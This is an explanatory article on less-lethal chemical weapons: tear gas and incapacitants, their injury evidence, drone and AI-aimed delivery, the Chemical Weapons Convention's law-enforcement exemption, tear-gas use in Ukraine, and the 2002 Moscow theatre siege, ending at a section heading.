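# Autonomous less-lethal weapons and the control of civilian populations

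## Tear gas, incapacitants and degrees of automation

Police, prison guards and soldiers use less-lethal weapons to subdue or disperse people with a lower risk of death than firearms carry. These weapons include tear gas, pepper spray, rubber and plastic bullets, water cannon and electric-shock devices such as the Taser. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows their police to use it domestically.

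For most of the history of tear gas, officers on the spot threw, sprayed or fired it. Since 2018 Israeli forces have also dropped it from drones, and police in other countries have bought similar aircraft. An Israeli company sells gun systems whose software uses artificial intelligence (AI) to follow a target. A state can now use force against a crowd from a distance, and perhaps with fewer officers. Whether existing rules cover such weapons depends on which chemical they release, what it does to the people who breathe it, and how much of the aiming and firing a person still does.

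### What the chemicals do

A *riot control agent* is a chemical that irritates the eyes, skin and airways, with effects that pass soon after exposure ends. Police today mainly use two kinds, CS and pepper spray. CS, the usual active ingredient of tear gas, is a powder at room temperature, not a gas. The US military adopted it in the 1950s to replace an older and more toxic irritant. Pepper spray is a concentrated extract of hot peppers or its synthetic equivalent. It was first used to deter wild animals (American postal workers carried it against dogs) and became a police weapon in the late 1980s. This history comes from *Lethal in Disguise 2: Chemical Irritants* (2023), part of a report on crowd-control weapons by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and its partners.

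Both irritants act on nerve receptors that normally detect heat and other sources of harm. The eyes stream and the lids clamp shut. The skin burns, and many people cough or struggle to breathe. The pain usually lasts less than an hour.

*CNS-acting chemicals*, also called incapacitants, act on the central nervous system instead. They include anaesthetics, sedatives and strong painkillers developed as medicines. As the dose rises, a person becomes drowsy, loses consciousness, breathes more weakly and finally dies. Thirty-nine states described this progression in a joint paper to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that implements the Convention. The paper, *Aerosolisation of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals for Law Enforcement Purposes* (2017), borrows a Swiss diplomatic phrase to explain the difference: riot control agents "make you run away from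 the scene", while incapacitants "make you fall down".

People who can run limit their own exposure, but people who have collapsed keep breathing whatever is in the air. The safety of tear gas therefore depends partly on people being able to leave, and it is less safe when police use it in a closed room or against people who have nowhere to go.

### Why the gap between disabling and killing matters

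Any chemical of this sort disables a person at one dose and kills at a larger one. Toxicologists call the gap between these doses the *safety margin*. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Toxic chemicals as weapons for law enforcement* (2013), this margin is large for riot control agents but tends to be very small for powerful anaesthetics.

Hospitals manage a small safety margin every day, but only for one patient at a time. An anaesthetist checks the patient's weight, age, allergies and general health, chooses a dose, then monitors the patient's breathing and keeps the airway open. None of this is possible with a crowd. The OPCW's scientific advisers gave three reasons why a CNS-acting chemical can have "a very low safety margin" as an aerosol: it spreads unevenly, people respond to it differently, and the user needs it to work fast. The organisation's member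 states repeated these reasons in *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021).

These reasons compound one another. Suppose police want everyone in a hall to fall asleep quickly. They have to release enough of the agent to affect the largest and most resistant adult, standing where the air is clearest. A child or an elderly person with weak lungs, standing where the cloud is thickest, then receives far more than it would take to disable them. That person suffers badly but recovers if the margin between a disabling dose and a lethal one is wide, and may die if it is narrow. No single amount is both enough for the first person and safe for the second, however well the police are trained.

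The British Medical Association made the same argument in a 2007 statement, which Medindia reprinted as *Using Drugs as Weapons can Never Be non Lethal Say Doctors*. Its head of science and ethics, Vivienne Nathanson, pointed out that people in a target group differ in weight and age, and that some may be pregnant or already ill. The chemical that Russian forces used to end the Moscow theatre siege in 2002 had already killed more than 130 hostages.

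Even with a wide safety margin, tear gas can still harm people in a mixed crowd. Children breathe faster than adults and have smaller bodies, and people with asthma or heart disease have less spare lung or heart capacity. An officer who fires a canister into a street cannot separate these people from the rest of the crowd.

### From "non-lethal" to "less-lethal"

In 1990 the United Nations adopted a set of principles on when police may use force and guns, which urged governments to develop "non-lethal incapacitating weapons". UN Human Rights' *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* quotes that phrase in explaining the background to its own newer term, "less-lethal". The old term fell out of use because such weapons "can, and do, kill", as the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime observes in a teaching module for university lecturers.

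*State violence against protesters* (McEvoy, Corney et al., 2024) follows the UN guidance in defining a less-lethal weapon as one that carries a lower risk of death or serious injury than a firearm in the course of its expected or reasonably foreseeable use. Firearms are so dangerous that a weapon can meet this test and still maim people regularly. The comparison also holds only for foreseeable use. A tear-gas canister that an officer fires at someone's head at close range acts as a heavy projectile.

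No authority certifies weapons as "less-lethal". McEvoy and colleagues note that there are no international technical, manufacturing or testing standards for these weapons, although some countries have national standards for a few of them. Police forces often have to rely on the manufacturer's own data and marketing.

### What the injury reviews found

In *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control*, Haar, Iacopino and colleagues (2017) tried to determine from the medical literature how often chemical irritants cause lasting harm. They searched four databases for work published in any language between January 1990 and March 2015. They kept 29 of the 1,714 studies they found and added two through experts and the reference lists of other papers. The 31 studies cover 11 countries. They excluded animal research and, as a rule, studies with fewer than five people, and they counted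 an injury only if a medical professional had documented it.

The 31 studies described 5,131 injured people. Two of them died and 58 suffered permanent disabilities. One passage in the paper gives 67 disabilities, but the itemised cases add up to 58. Of those disabled, 23 had lasting asthma or other breathing trouble, 18 had wounds from the munition itself, including blindness and amputations, 14 had persistent psychiatric symptoms and three had chronic skin conditions. Many people had several injuries. Of the 9,261 injuries, 8.7% were severe enough to need professional care, 17% were moderate, and the rest were mostly the tears and coughing that the chemicals are meant to cause.

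In one of the two deaths, a man in Bahrain stopped breathing after CS gas was fired inside a home. In the other, a projectile contributed to a fatal brain injury after protests in Nepal.

About one injury in eleven was severe and deaths were rare, but these figures do not measure the risk of being exposed. A single American study of ten years of pepper-spray cases from a poison-control system supplied 3,671 of the 5,131 injured people, and it recorded no deaths or permanent injuries. The overall severity rate therefore mostly describes hand-held pepper spray in the United States, used in all sorts of settings. Only ten of the 31 studies concerned protests. Nobody knows how many people breathed the gas without seeing a doctor, so the proportion of exposed people who were severely injured cannot be calculated. Haar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they decline to estimate the risk to an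 exposed population or to rank one chemical against another.

The count of deaths is almost certainly too low. Governments do not systematically report injuries from crowd control, and the review excluded news reports, many reports by campaign groups and most single-patient case reports. It also excluded indirect injuries, such as those from stampedes. Haar and colleagues list four stampedes that reportedly followed the use of irritants: at least 20 people died at a stadium in Egypt in 2015, 15 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2014, 11 in Zimbabwe the same year and 43 in South Africa in 2001. That makes at least 89 deaths, against two in the main count. Some biases have the opposite effect, since doctors are more likely to write up dramatic injuries.

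*Lethal in Disguise 2*, one of two later reviews that widened the search, covered January 2015 to February 2022 and included small case reports. It found 41 studies of 119,113 exposed people, of whom 19 were left with permanent disabilities and 14 died. About 4% of the injuries were severe. Three papers that summarise large databases account for most of the increase in people studied. They cover 104,940 people but give little detail about any of them.

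The reviewers attribute all 14 deaths, 11 in Iraq and three in Syria, to canisters that struck people on the head. Another sentence in the same passage attributes one death to respiratory arrest, so the exact figures call for some caution. Mukin, Affrita and Yudianto (2025), in *Morbidity and mortality of riot control agents exposure in several countries*, reviewed English-language research from 1974 to 2023 on 840 victims in ten countries and also found the highest death rate among people hit by canisters. In the medical literature, canister impacts kill more often than the chemical does, which is a concern for weapons that drop canisters from the air.

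There is also evidence in favour of irritants. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (2024) draws on more than 2,300 incidents from 17 American police agencies. In these incidents, chemical agents were less likely than other less-lethal weapons to lead to hospitalisation or death, while police dogs did the most harm. Spray may well be the best choice for an officer who has to subdue one violent person. The result does not transfer to a gas canister used on a crowd, where most of the people who breathe the gas have done nothing that would justify force against them.

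Long-term effects remain poorly understood. A University of Minnesota review found that most of the published research dates from the 1960s and 1970s, as Medical Xpress (2021) reported. Many of the older and better-controlled experiments used healthy volunteers, which makes them poorly suited to assessing the risk to infants and people with asthma. Some of the firmest evidence comes from the US Army. *Collateral damage* (2025), a study of protesters' hearts and lungs, cites data on more than 6,000 recruits exposed to CS during gas-mask training. Although the recruits were young and fit enough to enlist, their risk of acute respiratory illness rose after exposure, and the increase was larger at higher concentrations.

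Evidence from actual protests is weaker. *Health issues and healthcare utilization among adults who reported exposure to tear gas* describes a survey of 2,257 adults who reported exposure in Portland, Oregon, where police used tear gas repeatedly during the 2020 demonstrations. Seventy-two per cent described psychological effects such as fear, fatigue or anxiety, and many of those who menstruate reported heavier bleeding or worse cramps. But the respondents chose to take part and described their own symptoms, and a summer of street confrontations is stressful even without gas. The survey cannot replace a more rigorous study, but it gives good reason to run one.

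Better studies are hard to do because manufacturers disclose little about what their products contain, police keep patchy records of their use, and, according to *Lethal in Disguise 2*, no known biological marker shows afterwards that a patient breathed an irritant. Doctors often have to treat people without knowing what they inhaled.

### Three degrees of automation

The cases also require a distinction between degrees of automation, which depend on who or what picks the target and who or what fires. A weapon can fly, turn and fire with nobody near it while a person still makes every decision.

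A *remote-controlled weapon* is one that a person aims and fires from a distance. The simplest version of a sprinkler system for keeping cats off a vegetable bed works the same way. The gardener watches the bed through a camera, turns the nozzle from a phone and presses a button to spray.

With added software, the device could recognise a cat and keep the nozzle pointed at it as it moves, while the gardener still presses the button. This is the equivalent of an *AI-aimed weapon*, whose software finds or tracks the target while a person decides whether to fire.

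In the last version, the gardener switches on a motion sensor and goes to bed. The sprinkler soaks whatever sets it off, whether a cat or the neighbour's child. The gardener chose a kind of target but may never find out what the sprinkler hit. Similarly, an *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The ICRC explains in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2025) that such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", so its user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place.

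The motion sensor in this example contains no AI, but even a crude device can be fully autonomous, because autonomy depends on whether a person decides to fire rather than on how sophisticated the weapon is. An AI-aimed weapon is one step away from an autonomous one, because its software already finds and follows a target and would only need to be set to fire without a person's approval. A bystander might see no difference between the two.

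Most of the systems in the cases that follow are remote-controlled. The drones that have dropped tear gas on crowds had human operators, so *Lethal in Disguise 2: New Frontiers* classes them as "remotely-operated vehicles". A drone that holds its position in the wind or follows a programmed route is automating its flight, not the choice of whom to gas. The gun that the Israeli army installed at a checkpoint in Hebron in 2022 is closer to an AI-aimed weapon, since its apparent maker sells systems that use AI-based image processing to lock on to targets.

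A remote operator who watches a crowd on a screen may not notice that the people below have no way out, or that some of them are children. Protesters cannot talk to a drone, and a canister can fall on them without warning. *New Frontiers*, by civil-liberties groups, lists these dangers as concerns. It cites a review that found more than 3,700 drone-related injuries in American emergency departments between 2015 and 2020, but those were mostly cuts from the aircraft themselves. It gives no count of injuries from tear gas dropped by drones and describes the risks as still unclear.

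## The law-enforcement exemption in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention classes a chemical as a weapon mainly by its intended use, so the equipment alone rarely shows whether a state has broken the rules. Police may be acting lawfully when they use a drone to drop tear gas on a protest, but an army violates the Convention if it uses the same model of drone to drop the same grenade into a trench.

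### A ban defined by purpose

Each member state promises in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Article II defines every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*. Chlorine is an industrial chemical when a waterworks stores it to disinfect drinking water, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an army loads it into shells, even though it appears on none of the Schedules, the Convention's lists of chemicals for declaration and inspection. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers chemicals invented after the Convention was written.

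The Convention defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on living things can cause death, permanent harm or "temporary incapacitation". Tear gas temporarily incapacitates people, so, like any other toxic chemical, it needs a permitted purpose.

Article II also defines riot control agents. The definition covers irritants and chemicals with other "disabling physical effects", provided that the effects start rapidly and soon pass and that no Schedule lists the chemical. It does not specify how quickly the effects must start or end. Article I has a separate rule for these agents, which bars members from using them "as a method of warfare".

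The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and military activities that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare. The last item on the list, "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", is the law-enforcement exemption.

Suppose a police force buys CS for riot control. CS is toxic, but riot control is a permitted purpose. CS is also a suitable type of chemical for that purpose, since its effects pass quickly and no Schedule lists it. If the force buys no more than it could plausibly need for policing, its CS is not legally a chemical weapon. The same canisters become chemical weapons if the government later gives them to soldiers for an attack on an enemy position.

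The phrase "temporary incapacitation" in the Convention's definition of "toxic chemicals" is strong evidence that the term covers irritants, even though they also have their own definition and their own wartime rule. If it did not cover them, the types-and-quantities condition would not apply to tear gas, and a state could stockpile as much of it as it liked in any form.

The Convention also counts munitions and devices as chemical weapons if they are "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing a banned chemical. This clause covers fewer drones than it seems to. It refers back to the clause on chemicals, so a launcher for lawful police tear gas is also lawful. An ordinary camera drone adapted to carry a grenade may not count as "specifically designed".

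The Convention requires states to report very little about their riot control chemicals. *Drawing the line* (Crowley, 2013) explains that a member state must give the OPCW the name, structural formula and registry number of each chemical it keeps for riot control, and update the entry within 30 days of a change. It need not report how much it holds, where it keeps the stock, what equipment would deliver it, or whether soldiers or police control it. OPCW inspectors have no authority to routinely check these declarations. A country with a few crates of CS canisters could therefore file the same declaration as one with warehouses of CS mortar shells.

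### How tear gas got a rule of its own

Tear gas is banned in war, even though soldiers may lawfully shoot the same people, largely because of how it was used in Vietnam. American forces used more than 15 million pounds of CS, a tear gas, there in 25 types of weapon, according to an analysis by Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson that Crowley quotes. Aircraft dropped it on areas they were about to carpet-bomb, to force people out of their shelters, and American forces did not use it mainly to spare lives. Police use tear gas to disperse crowds, but in war it can drive soldiers out of cover and expose them to enemy fire.

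During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq used the tear gas CS alongside deadlier chemical agents and conventional weapons. United Nations inspectors later admitted that they had paid too little attention to Iraq's CS because they were unsure whether it counted as part of a chemical weapons programme. One of the lessons they drew was "do not downplay riot agents". Using tear gas in war also risks escalation, because troops who see a cloud drifting towards them cannot tell it from a lethal agent and may retaliate with one of their own.

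The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war, but governments argued for decades over whether "other gases" included tear gas. In 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that the Protocol covered all chemical agents of warfare, over the opposition of the United States, Australia and Portugal. Britain, which had begun using CS in Northern Ireland that summer, told Parliament in 1970 that CS fell outside the Protocol. When the United States ratified the Protocol in 1975, President Gerald Ford issued an executive order giving up the first use of riot control agents in war, except "in defensive military modes to save lives". Ford's examples included rescuing downed aircrew, controlling rioting prisoners of war and dealing with attackers who use civilians as a screen.

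This dispute continued when diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many delegations wanted to ban irritants in war outright, while the United States wanted to keep the uses in Ford's order. Hardly anyone wanted to stop police from using tear gas. The compromise banned irritants as a "method of warfare" and put law enforcement among the permitted purposes. It left "method of warfare" undefined, so each side could tell its own parliament that its reading had survived. The draft contained the wartime ban in its final wording by August 1992.

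The exemption covers law enforcement "including" domestic riot control, so it must also cover something else. One common explanation is executions, since some American states put prisoners to death with toxic chemicals and the United States would not have joined a treaty that outlawed this. But the wording does not mention executions, and some countries later argued that it also allowed incapacitants. The treaty's members rejected much of that argument in 2021, when they decided that releasing such chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement.

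### Who may enforce the law, and where

The Convention does not define law enforcement or limit it to police officers. In the phrase "law enforcement including domestic riot control", "domestic" modifies only "riot control". A government can therefore argue that its soldiers are enforcing the law when they guard prisoners abroad, patrol occupied territory or serve as peacekeepers.

There is a sensible argument that the exemption covers some actions by soldiers. An occupying army has a legal duty to keep public order, and its soldiers may face a riot in a prison camp they are guarding. If they are forbidden to use tear gas, they might use rifles instead. In 1997, the lawyer Abram Chayes and the biologist Matthew Meselson proposed limiting "law enforcement" to actions that are within a state's recognised power to enforce its own law or that the United Nations has specifically authorised, and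 excluding anything that amounts to a method of warfare. States have never adopted their guidelines.

American policy goes further. In 1994 the Clinton administration told the Senate that, under the prevailing international understanding, the Convention ruled out using tear gas wherever fighters and civilians were mixed, even to rescue aircrew. The Senate objected, and when it consented to ratification in 1997, it forbade the president to weaken Ford's order. It also required the president to certify that the Convention did not restrict American use of irritants, even against combatants, in certain peacekeeping missions and in conflicts to which the United States was not a party.

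The disagreement came up in preparations for the invasion of Iraq. In February 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, complained to Congress of a legal "straitjacket" and described cases in which tear gas might be more humane than bullets, such as when fighters hide among women and children. Britain was about to join the invasion, but its defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, ruled out British use of riot control agents in military operations. The UK (2024) has since told other OPCW members that using these agents as a method of warfare is "a clear breach" of Article I.

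Rumsfeld's example of a cave full of civilians is the best argument for the American reading, and a legitimate one. But that reading makes the exception depend on a commander's motive in the middle of a battle. Outsiders can establish that a unit released gas near enemy fighters, but seldom that it meant to save lives, and the US record in Vietnam is a reason not to take this on trust. The British rule has a drawback in rare cases but is much easier to check.

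### Types and quantities in practice

No annex to the Convention limits how much tear gas a police force may hold or release at once. In 2008, Crowley asked a British official whether large mortar shells, cluster munitions and rocket-propelled grenades filled with riot control agents broke the Convention. The official replied that this was for member states to judge "in the light of the circumstances", and that they had reached no common understanding, though Britain thought one would be helpful.

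Turkey is the clearest example of a state making that judgement about itself. A Turkish company had made and advertised a 120-millimetre mortar round filled with the tear gas CS. In 2011 Turkey's ambassador to the OPCW wrote to researchers that the Convention prohibited this round and any other mortar ammunition containing tear gas. This makes sense because police have no use for a weapon that lands gas on people too far away to see. Turkey destroyed the remaining rounds and told its licensed arms brokers not to trade in them, but its decision does not bind other states.

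During nationwide protests in Colombia in 2021, security forces used multi-barrel launchers that can fire 30 tear-gas projectiles in a salvo. *Regulation of Law Enforcement Use of Toxic Chemicals* (Crowley and Dando, 2021), presented to that year's Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of the Convention's members, stated that human-rights organisations had documented inappropriate use in several cities. In one case in May, the forces fired tear gas and stun grenades at peaceful protesters, which reportedly "generated chaos". The presentation did not name the country, but the reports cited for the episode in *Addressing the development and use of riot control agents* (Crowley, Dando and colleagues, 2023) concern Colombia.

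The launcher fired an ordinary police irritant, so the type of chemical raises no obvious problem under the types-and-quantities condition. Whether the quantity raises one depends on what is measured. In the definition of a chemical weapon, the condition applies to chemicals that a state intends for some purpose, which most naturally means its stock. A national police force can justify a large stock of tear gas, and a launcher that uses it up faster does not make the stock larger. Thirty officers with single-shot launchers could also produce much the same cloud.

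A decent reply is that riot control means getting people to disperse, and a crowd needs time and a way out to do that. If a salvo covers the whole street before anyone can leave, the amount no longer suits that purpose, however much the police have in storage. Crowley takes this approach, suggesting that the OPCW consider the total amount delivered, how fast it arrives, how wide an area it covers and how well officers can aim it. Crowley's proposed list of prohibited equipment includes multiple launchers that deliver "inappropriate amounts" of irritant in one firing cycle. The proposal doesn't set a number, however, and a footnote leaves it to the OPCW to decide what is inappropriate.

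The Convention's existing wording probably permits the Colombian launcher. If it were classed as a chemical weapon, Colombia would have to declare its launchers and destroy them under international inspection, and few governments with similar equipment would welcome that precedent. The objection to what the security forces did is much stronger, but it rests on human-rights law, which requires force to be necessary and proportionate in the circumstances. Crowley and Dando call the use "inappropriate", which is a much more cautious claim than calling it a breach of the Convention.

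A small drone that drops one canister releases less gas than a salvo of 30, so a limit on quantity would probably allow it. The objections to the drone concern aim, warning and the operator's distance from the crowd, and the convention's types-and-quantities condition mentions none of these.

### What campaigners have asked of the OPCW

Michael Crowley and Malcolm Dando, of the University of Bradford, have raised this problem with the OPCW for years, often with the Omega Research Foundation, a British group that tracks police and security equipment. Their main concern is "wide-area" delivery equipment, which can spread a lot of irritant over a large space or from a long way off. In a 2013 report, Crowley asked the OPCW for a procedure to decide which delivery systems the Convention prohibits, a published list of them, and fuller declarations from states. He asked members to separate equipment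 that may have a place in policing large disturbances from weapons that make sense only in war, and did not seek a ban on all wide-area equipment.

Remote control became a larger part of the campaign as drones spread. At the Convention's Fourth Review Conference in 2018, Omega Research Foundation warned members in *Action needed now on “remote control” tear gas delivery systems* that they were not adequately regulating systems including drones and fixed devices that release irritants indoors. In 2021 Crowley and Dando thought the world might be at "a tipping point". Researchers had previously found such systems mostly in brochures and at trade fairs, but by then security forces in the Middle East had dropped tear gas on protesters from drones, and Colombia had used its launchers.

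The OPCW's scientific advisers share part of this worry. Before the 2013 review they noted "isolated reports" that companies were selling munitions apparently designed to carry large amounts of irritant over long distances. In 2018 they warned that some systems could be filled with other chemicals, including nerve agents and incapacitants. By 2023, Crowley and colleagues report, the advisers were describing "continued development, testing, production, and promotion" of equipment that increasingly resembled military hardware. They are mainly concerned about arms control. A country that builds a long-range tear-gas weapon for its police has also built most of a chemical weapon, and its brief declarations to the OPCW would not reveal this.

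The campaigners' requests have grown more specific. *Development and use of riot control agents* (Crowley and Dando, November 2025) asked members to have the advisers work out what quantities police can safely and legitimately use. This would extend the advisers' earlier work identifying which chemicals count as riot control agents. But the advisers would have to start from the same dated research on CS, and Crowley and colleagues had asked governments in 2023 to pay for new studies.

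Even people who worry about police violence may have reason not to want the OPCW to write these rules. It is a disarmament body whose staff know about chemicals and munitions. Courts should decide whether an officer was right to fire at a particular crowd, because they can hear witnesses. The Convention gives members the right to use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes and leaves them to put its rules into national law. A single limit on irritants might be too generous for a narrow alley and too strict for a stadium, and a police chief could defend a brutal operation by showing that it stayed under the limit. If tight rules led officers to use batons or guns instead, protesters would be worse off.

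These are good reasons to leave individual decisions to national law, but weaker reasons to leave the equipment to it. National courts are least useful where the government that ordered the gas also controls the judges. Companies export launchers and drones, so loose rules in one country make the equipment available in others. A stock of long-range munitions also concerns neighbouring states, which have no say in how a foreign interior ministry equips itself. A modest division of labour seems possible, in which the OPCW rules on kinds of delivery system and national law governs each use.

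Members have not adopted even that. No policy-making body of the OPCW had formally addressed delivery systems when Crowley wrote in April 2013, and in November 2025 Crowley and Dando were still asking for a process to decide which ones the Convention prohibits. The one large success in policing concerned incapacitants. Members have found it easier to agree about tear gas in war than in policing. At the Conference of November 2024, 59 countries backed a statement against using riot control agents as a method of warfare, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has joined a statement in support of the implementation*. News reports from the Conference of 23 to 27 November 2026 covered Ukraine and the election of the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing committee, and mentioned no decision on police equipment.

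### Tear gas dropped on soldiers in Ukraine

The wartime ban is the clearer half of the rule, and both Russia and Ukraine have accepted it. Reports that Russian drones were dropping tear-gas grenades on Ukrainian positions began in late 2022. The purpose appears to be the same as in earlier wars. Western intelligence agencies found that Russian forces used the gas to drive troops out of trenches and then fired on them in the open, according to a Reuters report published by Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). In May 2024 the United States formally accused Russia of using irritants as a method of warfare. It also alleged that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, according to a Reuters report published by the South China Morning Post, *Ukraine war*. The laboratory findings that follow concern only CS.

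At Ukraine's request, OPCW experts made technical assistance visits and published three reports, in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. The first report was the first confirmation of riot control gas in areas of active fighting, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kyiv urges ‘decisive action’ after report on banned chemical weapons* (2024). The second confirmed a chemical agent in three incidents in October 2024 near the villages of Marivka and Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Ukraine* (2025). OPCW-approved laboratories independently tested the samples and identified the chemical, but Crowley and Dando stress that the reports did not identify who had used it.

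Ukraine tried to fill that gap itself. On 17 November 2026 it sent all 193 members of the OPCW a report on a single attack, on 20 September 2024. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), investigators concluded that a Mavic 3, a small consumer camera drone, had dropped a Russian-made CS grenade on a border guards' observation post near Illinka. They based this on physical evidence and a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. OPCW staff reviewed how Ukraine had collected the samples, handled the digital evidence and kept track of both, and found the procedures consistent with their own standards. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) says the Associated Press described the investigation as the first to link the gas to Russia's military.

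Russia denies using prohibited munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. In November 2024 it told the OPCW that the first investigation had confirmed the use of riot control agents only by Ukraine, according to the American think tank FDD (2024). Its foreign ministry later said it had sent the OPCW about 40 notes in three years with allegations against Ukraine, the state agency RIA Novosti reported in *МИД* (2026). Russia's envoy dismissed the new 79-page report, saying it rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026).

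There is evidence against Russia beyond Ukraine's Telegram post. Some scepticism about that post is fair, since Ukraine is a party to the war. Armies also capture each other's munitions, so a grenade's origin does not prove who dropped it. But the UK pointed out in 2024 that a reporter for the Russian state broadcaster RT had presented footage of Russian forces dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainian troops, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket denial. Luke Pollard, the British armed forces minister, has gone further and refers to Russia's "public admission" of using riot control agents on the battlefield, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK addresses Russian use of chemical weapons in Ukraine*.

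The scale of use is much less certain than the fact that it occurred. Ukraine had counted at least 4,600 cases by November 2024, according to FDD. In July 2025 Ukraine (2025) reported more than 9,905 cases between February 2023 and June 2025, after which 2,591 service members had sought medical care. Meduza reports that Ukraine's total had reached about 14,000 by November 2026, with troops needing medical attention in 3,000 of those cases. Ukraine compiled all of these figures, and they cover other hazardous chemicals as well as tear gas. It also acknowledged in 2025 that the "overwhelming majority" of cases involved munitions of unspecified types. The first two OPCW reports cover four incidents between them, which is enough to show that someone used CS in combat more than once but not to confirm a total in the thousands.

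The consequences so far have been mostly diplomatic. Britain imposed sanctions on Russia's chemical defence troops, their commander and two of their laboratories, Chemistry World reported. On 24 November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. It received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian agency UNN.

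A day later, non-proliferation officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) quotes their statement, which also asked for "the identification of perpetrators through the mechanisms of the OPCW". The list of signatories in *Ponad 30 państw potępiło Rosję za stosowanie zakazanych środków chemicznych* (Nasz Dziennik, 2026) includes every EU country, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia, but not the United States, which had made the same accusation two and a half years earlier.

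The OPCW has ways to do what the statement asks. In 2025, Crowley and Dando urged its members to send a fact-finding mission to Ukraine and set up a team mandated to name those responsible. The OPCW created one for Syria after a 2018 vote. It had issued no such finding of its own on Ukraine by late November 2026.

On 19 November 2026, Ukrainian prosecutors named the colonel commanding Russia's 345th Air Assault Regiment as a suspect, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine. They allege that troops under the colonel's orders dropped at least seven chemical grenades on border guards between September 2024 and January 2025. A notice of suspicion is not a conviction, and Ukraine has no obvious way to bring a serving Russian officer to trial.

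## The Moscow theatre siege of October 2002

In October 2002, Chechen separatists held about 900 people in a Moscow theatre and threatened to blow them up. Russian security forces used a sedating chemical to end the siege. Most of the hostages survived, but about 130 people died, nearly all of them after breathing the chemical. The siege was the hardest test of the law-enforcement exemption in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and lawyers and governments argued for years afterwards about whether the convention lets police use such chemicals.

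### The siege and the storming

More than 40 armed separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre on the evening of 23 October. They rigged the building with explosives, placed 18 suicide bombers among the hostages in the main hall and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Much of the public evidence about what followed is in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), which survivors and bereaved relatives brought against Russia.

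Over the next two days, journalists and politicians went in to talk to the hostage-takers. The hostage-takers released some children and foreigners and accepted food and water, but kept to their main demands. They also shot five people: three who had entered the theatre from outside, a hostage who resisted, and a fifth person hit by accident in the same incident. The government said these shootings showed that the group was ready to act. The relatives replied that the gunmen had taken the outsiders for spies and had not begun executing hostages.

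Sometime between 5 and 5.30 a.m. on 26 October, the security forces released the chemical into the main hall. Most people there lost consciousness within ten minutes. Special forces then stormed the building, shot most of the suicide bombers as they lay unconscious and killed the remaining hostage-takers in a gunfight. No bomb went off in the hall.

The government later told the court that it had meant to put the hostage-takers to sleep so that its forces would not need firearms, but its forces shot people who were asleep. Prosecutors justified the killings by saying that the hostage-takers had fired back or might have set off their explosives. A soldier entering a hall full of bombs may well not stop to check who is unconscious, but in this operation the chemical made lethal force easier to use, as tear gas had in Vietnam, rather than replacing it.

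### A rescue planned for a different disaster

The rescue services had spent two days preparing for an explosion. They parked bulldozers and cranes near the theatre, and the hospitals brought in extra surgeons. The Federal Security Service (FSB), whose deputy head commanded the operation, did not tell most of the doctors and rescue workers that it planned to use gas. Many of them realised that gas had been used from the state of the people they were carrying.

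An amateur video shows the first hostages coming out at 6.46 a.m. and the first ambulance arriving at 6.57. The mass evacuation began at about seven, at least 80 minutes after the gas was released, and most of the unconscious hostages had been breathing the contaminated air until then. Rescuers laid many of them on their backs, where a slack tongue or vomit could block the airway. An ambulance doctor who asked where to take two unconscious people was told "Anywhere!" Rescuers put other hostages on city buses. One paramedic rode with 22 hostages and had no drugs or equipment. She learned from a journalist on the bus that the security forces had used gas.

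One city hospital received 213 people within half an hour. The hospital nearest the theatre, 20 metres away, had more than 300 beds ready but recorded admitting only 89 surviving hostages that day. Several hospitals and ambulance crews ran short of naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid poisoning. About 60 of the dead had no trace of medical treatment on their bodies.

Health officials defended the operation as quick and well coordinated. The city had sent 458 ambulance teams, and the officials said the evacuation took an hour and a quarter. Several senior doctors testified that knowing the exact chemical would not have changed the treatment, since the symptoms pointed to an opioid. Many of the ambulance doctors and paramedics disagreed.

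Both groups may be right about their own work. A hospital toxicologist can recognise opioid poisoning without being told, but a rescue worker trained to dig people out of rubble may not know that an unconscious person needs to lie face down or on one side. The times of death also suggest that better care could have saved some people. Of the 60 deaths for which medical files gave an exact time, 49 came at eight o'clock or later, at least an hour after the mass evacuation began. These times are only a rough guide, because a doctor at one hospital testified that staff there completed the records that evening and estimated each time of death from when the patient arrived.

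### How many people died

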